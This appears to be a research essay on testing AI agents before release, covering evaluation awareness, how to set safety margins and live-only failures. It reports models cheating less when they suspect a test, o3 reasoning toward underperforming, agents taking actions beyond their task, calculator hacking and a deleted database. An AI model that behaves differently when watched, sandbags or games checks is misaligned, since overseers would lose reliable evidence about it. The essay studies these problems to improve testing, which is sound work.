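None of these measures shows whether recognition changes behaviour. The most direct way to find out is to raise or lower the model's suspicion that it is being tested and change nothing else. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs with cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose share fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task and calls it very tentative, but an effect like the one seen in Fable 5.2 would make a pessimistic test misleading.

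Anthropic has tried lowering recognition instead, by suppressing an internal direction associated with tests while the model runs. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that suppressing one such direction moderately increased misaligned behaviour. This may be because the model had been behaving better when it recognised the test. However, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) identifies neurons involved in both test recognition and refusal, so suppressing a "test" direction may instead reduce refusals directly, whatever the model believes about its situation.

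For other models, suspicion seems to matter less, or to have the opposite effect. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model mentions being tested much more often than its predecessors, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for different employees had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. An LLM judge flagged 140 of the 350 agents as possibly suspecting a test, and these agents deceived others about as often as the rest.

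The DeepMind team found that Gemini's behaviour depended on how it described the test. It took fewer unethical actions when it described the situation as a trap or a safety test, and more when it described it as a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. Overall, it behaved almost as badly in runs where it clearly reasoned that the scenario was contrived as in the other runs. The team concludes that alignment tests often do not give even a one-sided limit on live misbehaviour, which is what a pessimistic test is supposed to provide.

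These are associations, as the team says, and a model may describe a task as a puzzle because it is already inclined to cheat. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) shows how much this can matter in the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B. The model refused 45% of the time after one set of remarks that it might be in an ability test, and 75% of the time after a similar set about a safety test. But when the researchers cut the remark and let the model continue without it, refusals were only about 4 percentage points lower for the safety remark and not clearly different for the ability remark. The researchers do not treat even these results as causal, because the groups of continuations differed in other ways.

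Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model's recognition of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. An LLM judge produced that figure from readouts of the model's internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card doesn't give the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Someone setting a deployment gate would need to know both.

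### Whether harshness gives the test away

There is strong evidence that models can recognise conventional tests, but much weaker evidence that making a test more pessimistic makes it more recognisable. GPT-5.2's detector recognised mathematics problems about as reliably as alignment tests, even though mathematics problems involve no threat. Its reasoning mostly referred to the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

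An agent can also recognise a test because it resembles something from training. The June 2026 review reports that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations very similar to some it had used in training. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during the later stages of training, although the tests had not become harsher. Developers who repeatedly train an agent on their pessimistic scenarios could produce the same result.

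Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of harshness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a question-and-answer task in which o3 learns that it is being evaluated. In one version, a high score would block its deployment, and in the other, a low score would. During training, its reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform. The two versions had nearly the same format, so the conflict between scoring well and being deployed probably caused the increase. But o3 already knew it was being evaluated, so the experiment does not show that such a conflict helps a model discover an evaluation.

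In the other, smaller experiment, reported in *What does Claude do when it knows you're watching?*, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in 7 of 150 answers to threatening prompts and in none of 150 answers to neutral ones. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the mentions were concentrated in certain tasks. The experiment was also about prompts that refer to evaluation, so a customer's threat in an otherwise ordinary refund request might have no such effect.

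### Making a test harsh with ordinary events

A developer can reply that a test can be made harsh with ordinary problems instead of a murder plot. It can include more payment systems that time out, customers who lose patience and people who leave out their order numbers, without looking artificial. The refund shop could take examples from its own records. Realistic details may also help. According to the June 2026 review, adding typing errors and phrases such as "my teacher sent me this" sharply reduced recognition in one set of tests. Ivanov says that his LURE tests, which look for scheming, were indistinguishable from live data.

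This reply is good, but ordinary events can still make an agent suspect a test. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an agent built on GLM 5.2 that could not fetch a file because of a broken connection. The agent reasoned that the fault was part of a constructed test of its abilities, then tried workarounds that were outside its task. The failure was realistic, but the agent might not have responded that way with a real customer.

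Ordinary events can also be implausible in combination. If a tool failure, an angry customer and a missing order number each occur independently in 5% of live requests, all three occur together in 1 request in 8,000. A test in which every request has all three would be strange even though each problem is familiar. Giving more tasks a single problem would usually be more realistic than adding problems to every task.

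The DeepMind team says that it is very hard to get models to do anything surprising or concerning without some drama or other unnatural element. If a developer removes everything unusual, the agent may easily pass the resulting realistic test, and the developer may learn little about how it handles rare emergencies. But if the drama stays in, the test may show how the agent behaves in fiction rather than in real use.

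### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether pessimism itself makes an agent more likely to recognise a test, a developer would have to vary the simulation's harshness while keeping its format and realism the same. The refund shop could do this in four steps.

1. Take real requests and write three versions of each, with no failed tool calls, one failed call or three. Keep the instructions, tools, writing style and length the same, for example by replacing a failed call with a routine one in the mildest version.
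2. Assign the versions to runs at random. At each level of harshness, add a line to half of the runs saying that they are part of a test.
3. Record whether a separate detector labels each transcript as a test, whether the agent states a suspicion, and whether it makes a wrong payment.
4. Run the same detector on past live conversations with the same number of failed calls.

The fourth step is needed because real failures may also make an agent suspicious. If the detector flags 15% of simulated conversations with three failed calls and 15% of live ones, the harsher test has not made the agent more suspicious than real failures do. If it flags 40% of the simulated ones and still 15% of the live ones, something in the simulation is revealing that it is a test. The shop can compare this gap across the three levels to see whether harsher tests widen it.

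Adding the line shows how suspicion affects the agent's behaviour. If the line lowers the harm rate, and harshness raises recognition more in the simulator than in live use, the harsher test will tend to understate live harm. If the line makes no difference, recognition probably doesn't affect this agent's harm rate. But the agent may already suspect a test without the line, so the shop should also check the runs in which it seemed unsuspecting.

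The number of runs the shop needs depends on what it measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recognition from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 430 runs of each version. Detecting a fall in wrong payments from 0.12% to 0.06% would take about 39,000 runs of each. If the shop used only awkward claims, on which the agent might make wrong payments 6% of the time, it could detect a fall to 3% with about 750 runs of each.

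The shop would have to repeat the experiment whenever it changed the underlying model. A result from Fable 5.1 would have suggested that telling the agent about the test hardly mattered, but the next version cheated about four-fifths less when told about it.

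## How to set the level of pessimism

Developers often set a gate's level of pessimism with a round number, such as "double it to be safe", which is hard to defend. It is better to start from the consequences of each of the gate's two possible mistakes.

### From costs to a probability

Let *p* be the probability, given everything the developer knows after the test, that the agent's live harm rate is above the tolerable rate. Let *C*(harm) be the loss from a false pass and *C*(block) the loss from a false block. Releasing the agent then costs *p* × *C*(harm) on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*(block). Releasing is cheaper if

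*p* < *C*(block) / (*C*(block) + *C*(harm)).

If harm costs 99 times as much as a false block, the threshold is 1%. If the two cost the same, it is 50%.

Suppose, as before, that the refund agent saves the shop 10 cents per request and a wrong payment costs $100, so the shop breaks even at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the live rate will be either 0.04% or 0.12%, the shop gains 6 cents per request in the first case and loses 2 cents in the second. The threshold is 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, so the shop should release the agent unless it is more than 75% sure that the rate will be 0.12%. The threshold is lenient because 0.12% is only slightly above the break-even rate.

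Now suppose the bad agent falls for a popular trick and pays wrongly on 6% of requests. It would lose the shop $5.90 per request, and the threshold would drop to 1%. Both agents count as unsafe under a limit of 0.1%, so the shop has to ask how bad an unsafe agent would be as well as how likely it is.

The threshold also depends on how long each mistake lasts. If the shop would notice the 6% agent and withdraw it within a week, while a blocked agent would wait ten weeks for its next review, the comparison is between one week of losses and ten weeks of lost savings, and the threshold rises to about 9%.

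A confidence bound accounts only for sampling error, so it does not give the developer *p*. If the shop thinks there is a 10% chance that its simulator understates the rate of wrong payments by a factor of three, then a simulated rate of 0.04% leaves about a 10% chance that the live rate is 0.12%, even after ten million simulated tasks. Getting *p* below 1% usually requires learning more about the simulator.

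### What replaces a blocked agent

In the earlier example, the clerks who would replace a blocked agent make 30 wrong payments per 10,000 requests. Even an agent with a live rate of 0.12% would make only 12, so deploying it would prevent 18. *C*(harm) is then negative, and the shop has no reason to block the agent on this ground, whatever *p* is. A limit of 0.1% makes sense only if the clerks do better than that, or if the agent's mistakes are worse than theirs, for example because a fraudster who finds a trick can repeat it a thousand times overnight.

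*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the same point about the rule that anyone who creates a potential risk must first prove it harmless. It rejects the strong form of this rule because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the rule forbids them all. A gate that blocked every agent that might make a wrong payment would have the same fault, since the clerks could not pass it either.

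People who run gates also have a personal reason to undercount false blocks. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US drug regulator puts too much weight on approving bad drugs and too little on withholding good ones, partly to avoid blame. An agent's developer faces a similar incentive. Customers can complain in public when an agent loses them money, but if the agent is blocked and a clerk makes the mistake instead, they will never know that the agent would have got it right. Writing down *C*(block) before the test makes the losses from false blocks harder to ignore.

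### The case against conservative estimates

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser criticized conservative risk estimates, mainly because such estimates can leave people less safe. They were writing about US agencies, especially the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose policy makers usually received only a "plausible upper bound" on a cancer risk and seldom the most likely figure.

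They give the example of two chemicals. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. Judged by the upper bound, B looks ten times as dangerous as A. But the overall chance of getting cancer from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A. A regulator who bans B to be safe therefore doubles the risk if people use A instead.

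Uneven exaggeration can also reverse a ranking. If A is twice as dangerous as B, but the assessor overstates A's risk twofold and B's tenfold, B appears two and a half times as dangerous as A. The refund shop would make this mistake if it multiplied a new agent's simulated harm rate by five and compared the result with the old agent's measured live rate. The new agent might cause harm a third as often and still look more dangerous. Nichols and Zeckhauser noticed the same bias in favour of existing products, whose risks often go unassessed when a safer product could replace them.

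The EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol involved two risk estimates with unequal pessimism. The agency estimated that the change might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease. Critics warned that it could increase benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate extrapolated from heavily exposed workers to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower, while the lead estimate counted only effects documented near existing levels and left out women. The lopsided comparison did no damage, because even the inflated benzene figure for service stations came to fewer than four cases a year.

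Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend estimating the expected risk and accounting for any dislike of that risk when making the decision. A homeowner may pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. The homeowner can do this without pretending that the chance is 1 in 500. Similarly, a shop that dreads wrong payments can raise *C*(harm) and leave its estimate of 0.04% unchanged.

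If every wrong payment costs the same, this method reduces to comparing the expected live harm rate with the break-even rate. With a 90% chance of a 0.04% rate and a 10% chance of a 0.12% rate, the expected rate is 0.048%, which is below break-even, so the shop should release the agent. If the less likely rate is 6% instead of 0.12%, the expected rate rises to 0.64%, which is above break-even, and the shop should not release it.

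### The reply for irreversible harm

The best reply comes from the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix that one member of a committee on EPA risk assessment wrote for the side that favoured caution. It argues that the public would rather waste money than lose lives, perhaps because lost lives are harder to reverse. In its example, a sensible traveller who doesn't know whether the airport will have a 20-minute queue allows for one, because arriving ten minutes early is much less bad than arriving ten minutes late.

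Nichols and Zeckhauser could accept the traveller's caution, which comes entirely from the consequences of missing the flight. The remaining dispute is whether to put caution into the estimate or the decision. For agents, the decision is the better place, because a developer uses the same estimate for several purposes. The shop may want a cautious figure when deciding whether to release the agent, but it needs an unbiased one to compare the agent with its clerks or to work out how much to set aside for losses.

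A simple cost ratio can fail to account for irreversibility. The shop can release a blocked agent next month, but it cannot restore a deleted database that has no backup. If another month of testing would bring useful evidence, *C*(block) is only the value of a month's work by the agent, which lowers the threshold. This argument for waiting is weak if no new evidence is coming, or if the clerks can also delete the database.

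The National Academies appendix also has a mathematical argument. Suppose an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. If the error is lognormal (its logarithm is normally distributed), the mean risk is 14 times the median, because a few very high possibilities pull it up. The 90th percentile is 19 times the median, so even an estimate that sounds very cautious is not far above the expected value that Nichols and Zeckhauser want. But the argument holds only when uncertainty is enormous. If the typical error is a factor of 2, the mean is only 1.3 times the median, while the 95th percentile is 3.1 times the median.

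### How margins compound

Developers usually add more than one margin. The person who writes the simulated customers makes them a bit too dishonest, the person who builds the grader assumes it misses more than it probably does, and a manager makes the pass mark twice as strict. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if an estimate is the product of five factors and an assessor doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high.

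In terms of probability, suppose the live harm rate is a product of *n* independent lognormal factors, each with the same spread *σ* on the logarithmic scale. The 95th percentile of one factor is 1.645*σ* above its median. Setting all *n* factors there puts the product 1.645*nσ* above its own median. But the spread of the product is only *σ*√*n*, because high values of some factors tend to offset low values of others. The product is therefore

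1.645*nσ* / (*σ*√*n*) = 1.645√*n*

standard deviations above its median, whatever *σ* is.

| Factors set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the resulting estimate | Chance that the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 |

To get 95% confidence overall, a developer would have to set each of three factors at about its 83rd percentile, or each of five factors at about its 77th.

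*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) shows that the effect depends on the number of factors, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. If one factor is ten times as uncertain as the other two, setting all three at the 95th percentile puts their product at only about the 97.5th. If the factors always rise and fall together, there is no compounding. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) re-examined five published analyses as well as simple products like this one, and found the effect dramatic in some cases and less notable in others.

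For the refund shop, suppose three things could make the live rate higher than the simulated one: more awkward claims, more persuasive fraudsters and a grader that misses mistakes. The shop's best guess is that each multiplies the rate by 1, with a 5% chance that the factor is above 2. Doubling the simulated rate three times gives 0.32%. The 95th percentile of the combined factor is only about 3.3, which gives 0.13%. The agent fails the gate at either rate. But a future agent could pass with at most 1 wrong payment in 10,000 simulated tasks if the shop used three separate margins, or 3 if it used the combined margin.

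A test is therefore easier to interpret if the developer uses a best estimate at every step and applies one explicit margin at the end. A manager can see that the shop multiplied 0.04% by 3.3, ask why, and compare that factor with later results. Nobody can do this if the shop spreads the margin across the customers' instructions, the grader and the pass mark, or states it only as a setting such as Khor and Weng's *k*.

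### Calibrating a margin from past errors

The margin should reflect how wrong the simulator has been before. OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 are among the few public records a developer can use to set it. Multiplying each forecast by five would have put 19 of them at or above the live rate. The exception is calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and occurred at 35.2. Multiplying by five would have raised that forecast only to 8.5, so the model would still have passed a gate with a limit of 10 per 100,000.

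The same factor would block the refund agent, because 0.04% becomes 0.2%. To pass, an agent could make no more than 2 wrong payments in 10,000 simulated tasks.

The table applies several factors to the rates that Williams and colleagues published, to show the false passes and false blocks that would have resulted if each of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour had its own gate. Every release would have been a false pass if the limit had been half the eventual live rate, and every block would have been a false block if the limit had been twice that rate.

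| Margin | Forecasts at or above the live rate | False passes, with the limit at half the live rate | False blocks, with the limit at twice the live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Forecast × 2 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Forecast × 5 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Forecast × 21 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Larger of the forecast and the previous model's live rate, × 2 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

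With these limits, raising the factor from 2 to 5 would have prevented no false passes and added nine false blocks. The last rule produced fewer false passes and fewer false blocks than the fivefold factor, because the previous model's rate of calculator hacking was already 11.0, which made the forecast of 1.7 look doubtful. However, that rule comes from the same 20 results it is scored on, so a developer should test it on another release before relying on it.

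The errors also show why an average can be cautious. The live rate averaged 2.4 times the forecast. That is higher than the ratio in 16 of the 20 categories, because calculator hacking pulls the average up. This is the National Academies' argument on a small scale. Even a developer who follows Nichols and Zeckhauser and wants only the expected rate would have had to multiply these forecasts by 2.4. For the refund agent, that gives a rate of 0.097%, just within the limit.

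A record of 20 errors cannot support a very low threshold. If past and future errors are independent and come from the same distribution, the chance that the next one is larger than all *n* past errors is 1/(*n* + 1). That is about 5% for 20 errors, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. OpenAI's 20 errors are equivalent to fewer than 20 independent ones, because they share a simulator and graders.

Fitting a curve to the errors doesn't solve this problem. A lognormal curve fitted to the 20 ratios implies a factor of about 5.5 for 95% coverage and 9.4 for 99%. Under that curve, an error as large as the one for calculator hacking should occur about once in 2,000 forecasts, but one occurred in these 20.

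Errors also change from one release to the next. Among the nine kinds of disallowed content, the worst underestimate for GPT-5.1 was a live rate about twice the forecast. A developer who rounded that up and multiplied the GPT-5.2 forecasts by 2.5 would still have underestimated two of the nine live rates, which were about four times as high as forecast.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) explains why a simulator's good record may not carry over to a new driving program. Suppose a simulator predicts one program's accident rate almost perfectly. A new program might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't react as people would, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes, even though it is still accurate for the old program.

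A factor based on old errors can also be too large, if the developer has since repaired their cause, as OpenAI may have done.

### Reasonable worst cases in automated driving

Engineers of self-driving cars cannot plan for the worst imaginable behaviour by everyone else. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye point out that a car surrounded by other cars cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it. A car that tried to come close to such a guarantee would drive so defensively that it confused other drivers and blocked traffic. The researchers' model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead requires a car never to cause an accident and to allow for other drivers' *reasonable* mistakes.

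RSS turns this into a minimum distance to the car in front. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains, the distance has to be safe even if the rear car accelerates as hard as it can for its whole reaction time while the front car brakes as hard as it can. In the formula given in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), with simpler symbols, the distance is

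*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*).

Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the reaction time, *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration, *b* is the braking it can reliably achieve, and *B* is the front car's maximum braking. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

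The choice of *B*, the hardest the front car is assumed to brake, sets most of the pessimism. For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, *a* = 2 and *b* = 5 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 14 metres if *B* is 5. It rises to 34 metres if *B* is 10, and to 54 metres if the front car could stop instantly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave such values to discussion with regulators. The engineering association IEEE (2022) described two precedents: a German rule that vehicles in front can be assumed to brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, and a United Nations rule that treats any demand for braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency.

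The IEEE 2846 standard lists which movements of other road users developers must make assumptions about in common situations. For a car following another, the list contains the front vehicle's braking. For a pedestrian at a crossing, it includes the person's speed and how quickly they may turn. The assumptions must cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Developers still have to choose the numbers, and the figures in a companion review vary widely. Walking speeds averaged about 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second, but the highest figure for a running jaywalker was 12.4, roughly the top speed of an Olympic sprinter.

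The refund shop could copy this method by listing what customers and payment systems do and setting a limit for each from its own records. It might assume that awkward claims never exceed 7.5% of requests, the highest share it has seen. This needs no record of past forecasts, so a developer can use it for a first agent. But the method works for braking because harder braking by the car in front always requires a longer gap. The shop often can't tell which conditions are harsher for its agent. Setting every value at its limit at once also compounds the margins, and the list covers only what the shop thought to include. IEEE's working group says the standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

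### Bank capital that rises with missed forecasts

Banks that use their own models to measure trading risk have to forecast, each day, a loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. The more often a bank's losses exceed its forecasts, the more capital its supervisor makes it hold. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules for banks, sets the multiplier according to the number of misses in the past 250 trading days:

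- up to 4 misses: 1.50;
- 5 misses: 1.70;
- 6 to 9 misses: 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 and 1.92;
- 10 or more misses: 2.00, and the supervisor may ban the model.

An accurate model should produce two or three misses a year. The Basel Committee increases the penalty with the number of misses, and its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why it didn't instead reject every model above a single cut-off. Rejecting models with five or more misses would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate ones and accept 12.8% of those whose forecasts really hold on only 97% of days. Raising the cut-off to seven would reduce the first error to 1.4% but increase the second to 37.5%.

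Five misses in 250 days suggest that losses stay within the forecast on 98% of days instead of 99%. If losses follow a normal distribution, multiplying the forecast by about 1.13 restores 99%. The penalty therefore raises the multiplier by that factor, from 1.50 to 1.70. The Basel Committee adds that extreme losses are often more common than a normal distribution implies, which may call for larger increases.

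An agent developer could use the same idea by publishing an upper limit with every forecast, counting how often live harm exceeds it, and raising the safety factor on a schedule agreed beforehand. That would take the decision away from people who are keen to release the next version. But counting misses ignores their size, so calculator hacking would count once whether OpenAI's forecast was wrong by a factor of 6 or 21. A developer also gets live results only for agents it releases, whereas a bank sees its profit or loss every day. Misses would reveal a safety factor that is too small, but one that is too large could stay that way for years because false blocks leave no record.

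### Best estimates in nuclear regulation

US nuclear regulators started with fixed conservative rules and later added an alternative. Since 1974, owners of common types of reactor have had to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would not exceed 2,200 °F if the reactor lost its cooling water. The original rules, known as Appendix K, prescribed many of the assumptions. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the calculation to assume that a shortage of steam never slows the reaction between steam and hot metal.

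Years of experiments then showed that the real temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the old rules had restricted how some plants could operate. They had also diverted effort from real safety questions to analyses with "assumptions known to be nonphysical".

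In 1988 the commission began to accept realistic calculations if the owner also estimates their uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limit. Owners may still use Appendix K instead. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives the usual standard as a probability of at least 95%, at a confidence level of at least 95%. One way to meet it is to run the calculation 59 times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and get a result within the limit every time. If 5% of outcomes were over the limit, the chance of this happening would be less than 5%.

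The NRC guide recommends the single explicit margin described earlier. A model should predict the average of the experimental data, not an upper bound on it. If the model leaves something out, the owner should normally widen the stated uncertainty instead of shifting the result in the safe direction. Owners also don't need to combine conditions that cannot occur together, such as the uneven power of new fuel and the leftover heat of old fuel. The refund shop could likewise drop simulated customers who are new to the shop but dispute a three-year-old order.

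Current rules also cover errors in the model. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* requires an owner who finds an error to estimate its effect on the calculated temperature. If the effect is more than 50 °F, the owner has 30 days to report it and propose a date for a new analysis. The effects of several small errors are added by absolute size, so errors of +30 °F and −30 °F count as 60 °F, and the owner can't treat them as harmless because they cancel.

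The nuclear method produces the most informative result, but it needs evidence that most agent developers don't have. The commission relaxed its rules after 14 years of research had measured how conservative they were. A developer with a new agent and no live record is closer to the position of the regulators in 1974. That developer can reasonably start with a few fixed assumptions, as the driving engineers do, and replace them with measured uncertainty as results come in. The developer can then use the banks' schedule to keep the margin up to date.

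### A procedure for setting the level

Taken together, these methods suggest six steps.

1. List each type of harm separately, with a tolerable rate for each and the rate for whoever would do the work without the agent.
2. For each harm, estimate *C*(harm) and *C*(block), including how long each mistake would last, and calculate the highest acceptable *p*.
3. Use a representative simulation to get a best estimate of the harm rate. Correct it for known faults and for the number of versions tried. If an earlier agent has a live record, investigate any forecast that is far below it.
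4. Multiply the estimate by one factor, based on past ratios of live to simulated rates. If there are none, use bounded assumptions drawn from real records, and call the result provisional.
5. Write down the factor, the pass mark, the number of tasks and what happens after an inconclusive result before running the test. Anyone who wants to change them afterwards can do so only for the next agent.
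6. After release, grade live tasks in the same way as the simulated ones and add the new ratio to the record. Revise the factor on fixed dates, downwards as well as upwards, and rerun the current agent whenever the simulator changes.

The refund shop might end up with the following levels.

| Harm | Cost of a false pass compared with a false block | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Single wrong payment | One-third | 75% |
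| One customer's address shown to another | 19 times | 5% |
| Refund of every order on an account | 99 times | 1% |

For single wrong payments, the expected rate is enough. If the shop used OpenAI's average ratio of 2.4 until it had its own, the agent would narrowly qualify for release. For addresses, the shop might use the fivefold factor, although that factor comes from a different kind of agent and a short record.

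For account-wide refunds, no factor based on 20 past errors can justify a 1% threshold. The shop would do better to have its payment system block any refund after an account's first each day unless a clerk approves it. The agent could still be tricked, but the shop would lose much less each time, and it could recalculate *C*(harm) and set a threshold that its evidence can support.

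## Failures that appear only in live use

Safety factors such as those for OpenAI's forecasts multiply a harm rate measured in simulation. Suppose the refund shop's simulator gives customers no way to trigger a refund of every order on an account. The agent will make no such refunds in 10,000 simulated tasks, so their estimated rate will be zero however large the safety factor is.

A live-only failure is one whose cause is absent from the simulator, so no simulated run can show it. A rare failure can produce the same test result, a count of zero, but its cause is present in the simulator, and enough runs or harsher conditions will eventually bring it out.

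### Why a count of zero is ambiguous

Suppose harm can come from several causes, with at most one present in any task. Let *a*ᵢ be the share of live tasks in which cause *i* is present, and *b*ᵢ the chance that the agent then does harm. The live harm rate is

*r* = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ.

The simulator has its own share for each cause, *a*′ᵢ, so if the agent behaves the same way in both places, the simulated rate is

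*s* = Σ *a*′ᵢ*b*ᵢ.

A rare cause has a small but positive *a*′ᵢ, which a developer can raise by making the scenarios harsher, but an absent cause has an *a*′ᵢ of zero, so its term disappears however dangerous the cause is. A safety factor might still cover the missing harm by luck, if other causes produce enough of the same kind of harm in the simulator.

A confidence bound gives a positive failure rate even when the failure never occurs in simulation. If an agent issues no account-wide refunds in 10,000 simulated tasks, the 95% upper bound is 0.03%. But the bound is the same whether or not the simulator contains the cause of the failure, so it limits only the simulated rate. A haircut that adds a fixed amount to the simulated rate also gives a positive estimate, but simulated runs can't be used to determine how large that amount should be.

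For rare failures, the remedy is the one that Williams and colleagues suggest, oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results. Suppose a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations happens only in one type of conversation, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the total, and in 1 in 1,000 of those. A random sample of 1 million would contain about 100 conversations of that type and, on average, a tenth of a catastrophe. If the developer instead gives 50,000 of the places to that type, about 50 catastrophes should occur, and the estimated live rate is

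(50/50,000) × (1/10,000) = 1 in 10 million.

The random error in this estimate would usually be less than about 30% of the true value. But the developer has to know which type of conversation is dangerous, and needs about 500 million past conversations to find 50,000 of that type.

Oversampling cannot work if the records contain no examples of the type. Williams and colleagues warn that a new model may have abilities that old conversations do not bring out, and that their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in model capabilities. If the shop gives its agent a new tool for changing customers' bank details, and no old chat contains a request that the tool could fulfil, the sample for that type is empty and the fraction to be reweighted is 0/0.

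A failure counts as live-only only if no setting of the existing simulator, however harsh, would have produced it. A failure that developers missed because they didn't run the right test doesn't qualify. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was reacting to mismatched credentials, which a developer could easily reproduce with a mock database. Even when a failure is live-only, someone might have been able to add the missing cause to the simulator before release.

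### A drug trial whose test animals lacked the mechanism

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate T cells (a type of white blood cell) through the CD28 receptor. Within 90 minutes all six had a severe inflammatory reaction, and within 16 hours they were critically ill, with lung injury and kidney failure. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006, *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*).

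The drug's developer had tested it on monkeys, which serve the same purpose before a first human trial as a simulator does before an agent's release. According to the review *TGN1412*, monkeys had received 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four consecutive weeks without harm. Sims explains in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* how that result led to the human dose, and what dose a calculation based on the drug's action in human cells would have given.

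| Step | Dose (mg per kg) |
|---|---|
| Dose that did the monkeys no harm | 50 |
| Equivalent human dose | 16 |
| After the usual minimum safety factor of 10 | 1.6 |
| Dose given to the volunteers, after a factor of 160 | 0.1 |
| Starting dose suggested by the drug's action in human cells | 0.001 |

The safety factor was 16 times the usual minimum, and it was still far too small. For a 70-kilogram man, 0.1 mg per kg is 7 mg, which produces a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar in the blood plasma. The share of receptors that an antibody occupies is

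free antibody / (free antibody + *K*),

where *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half of them, in this case 1.88 nanomolar. About 17.8 nanomolar of the antibody would have remained free, so it would have occupied about 90% of the CD28 receptors. For a drug that switches cells on, Sims considers less than 10% more appropriate.

A harsher monkey test would not have revealed the danger. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* attributes the reaction to effector memory T cells, which carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys. Even at double the dose, the antibody could not have activated these cells in the monkeys. This may not be the whole explanation. *Living in LALA land* points out that the antibody's other end also had to attach to a receptor, and argues that researchers underestimated this part of the mechanism.

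In 2006, nobody knew about the difference in memory cells, and according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, it took six years to work out why the animal tests had failed. But researchers could have imagined a severe reaction in humans without knowing this. In 2003, researchers had published measurements of how human T cells responded to the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived. Sims calculates that the lowest effective concentration in that experiment corresponds to a human dose of about 0.003 mg per kg, roughly a thirtieth of what the volunteers received. The figure is not decisive, because Sims calculated it after the disaster and nobody knew how the two antibodies compared in strength, but the 2003 measurements could have provided a warning.

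Researchers later reproduced the reaction in the laboratory by fixing TGN1412 to a surface before exposing human white blood cells to it. The monkey tests had missed the failure, but a different test could have revealed it before the drug was given to people.

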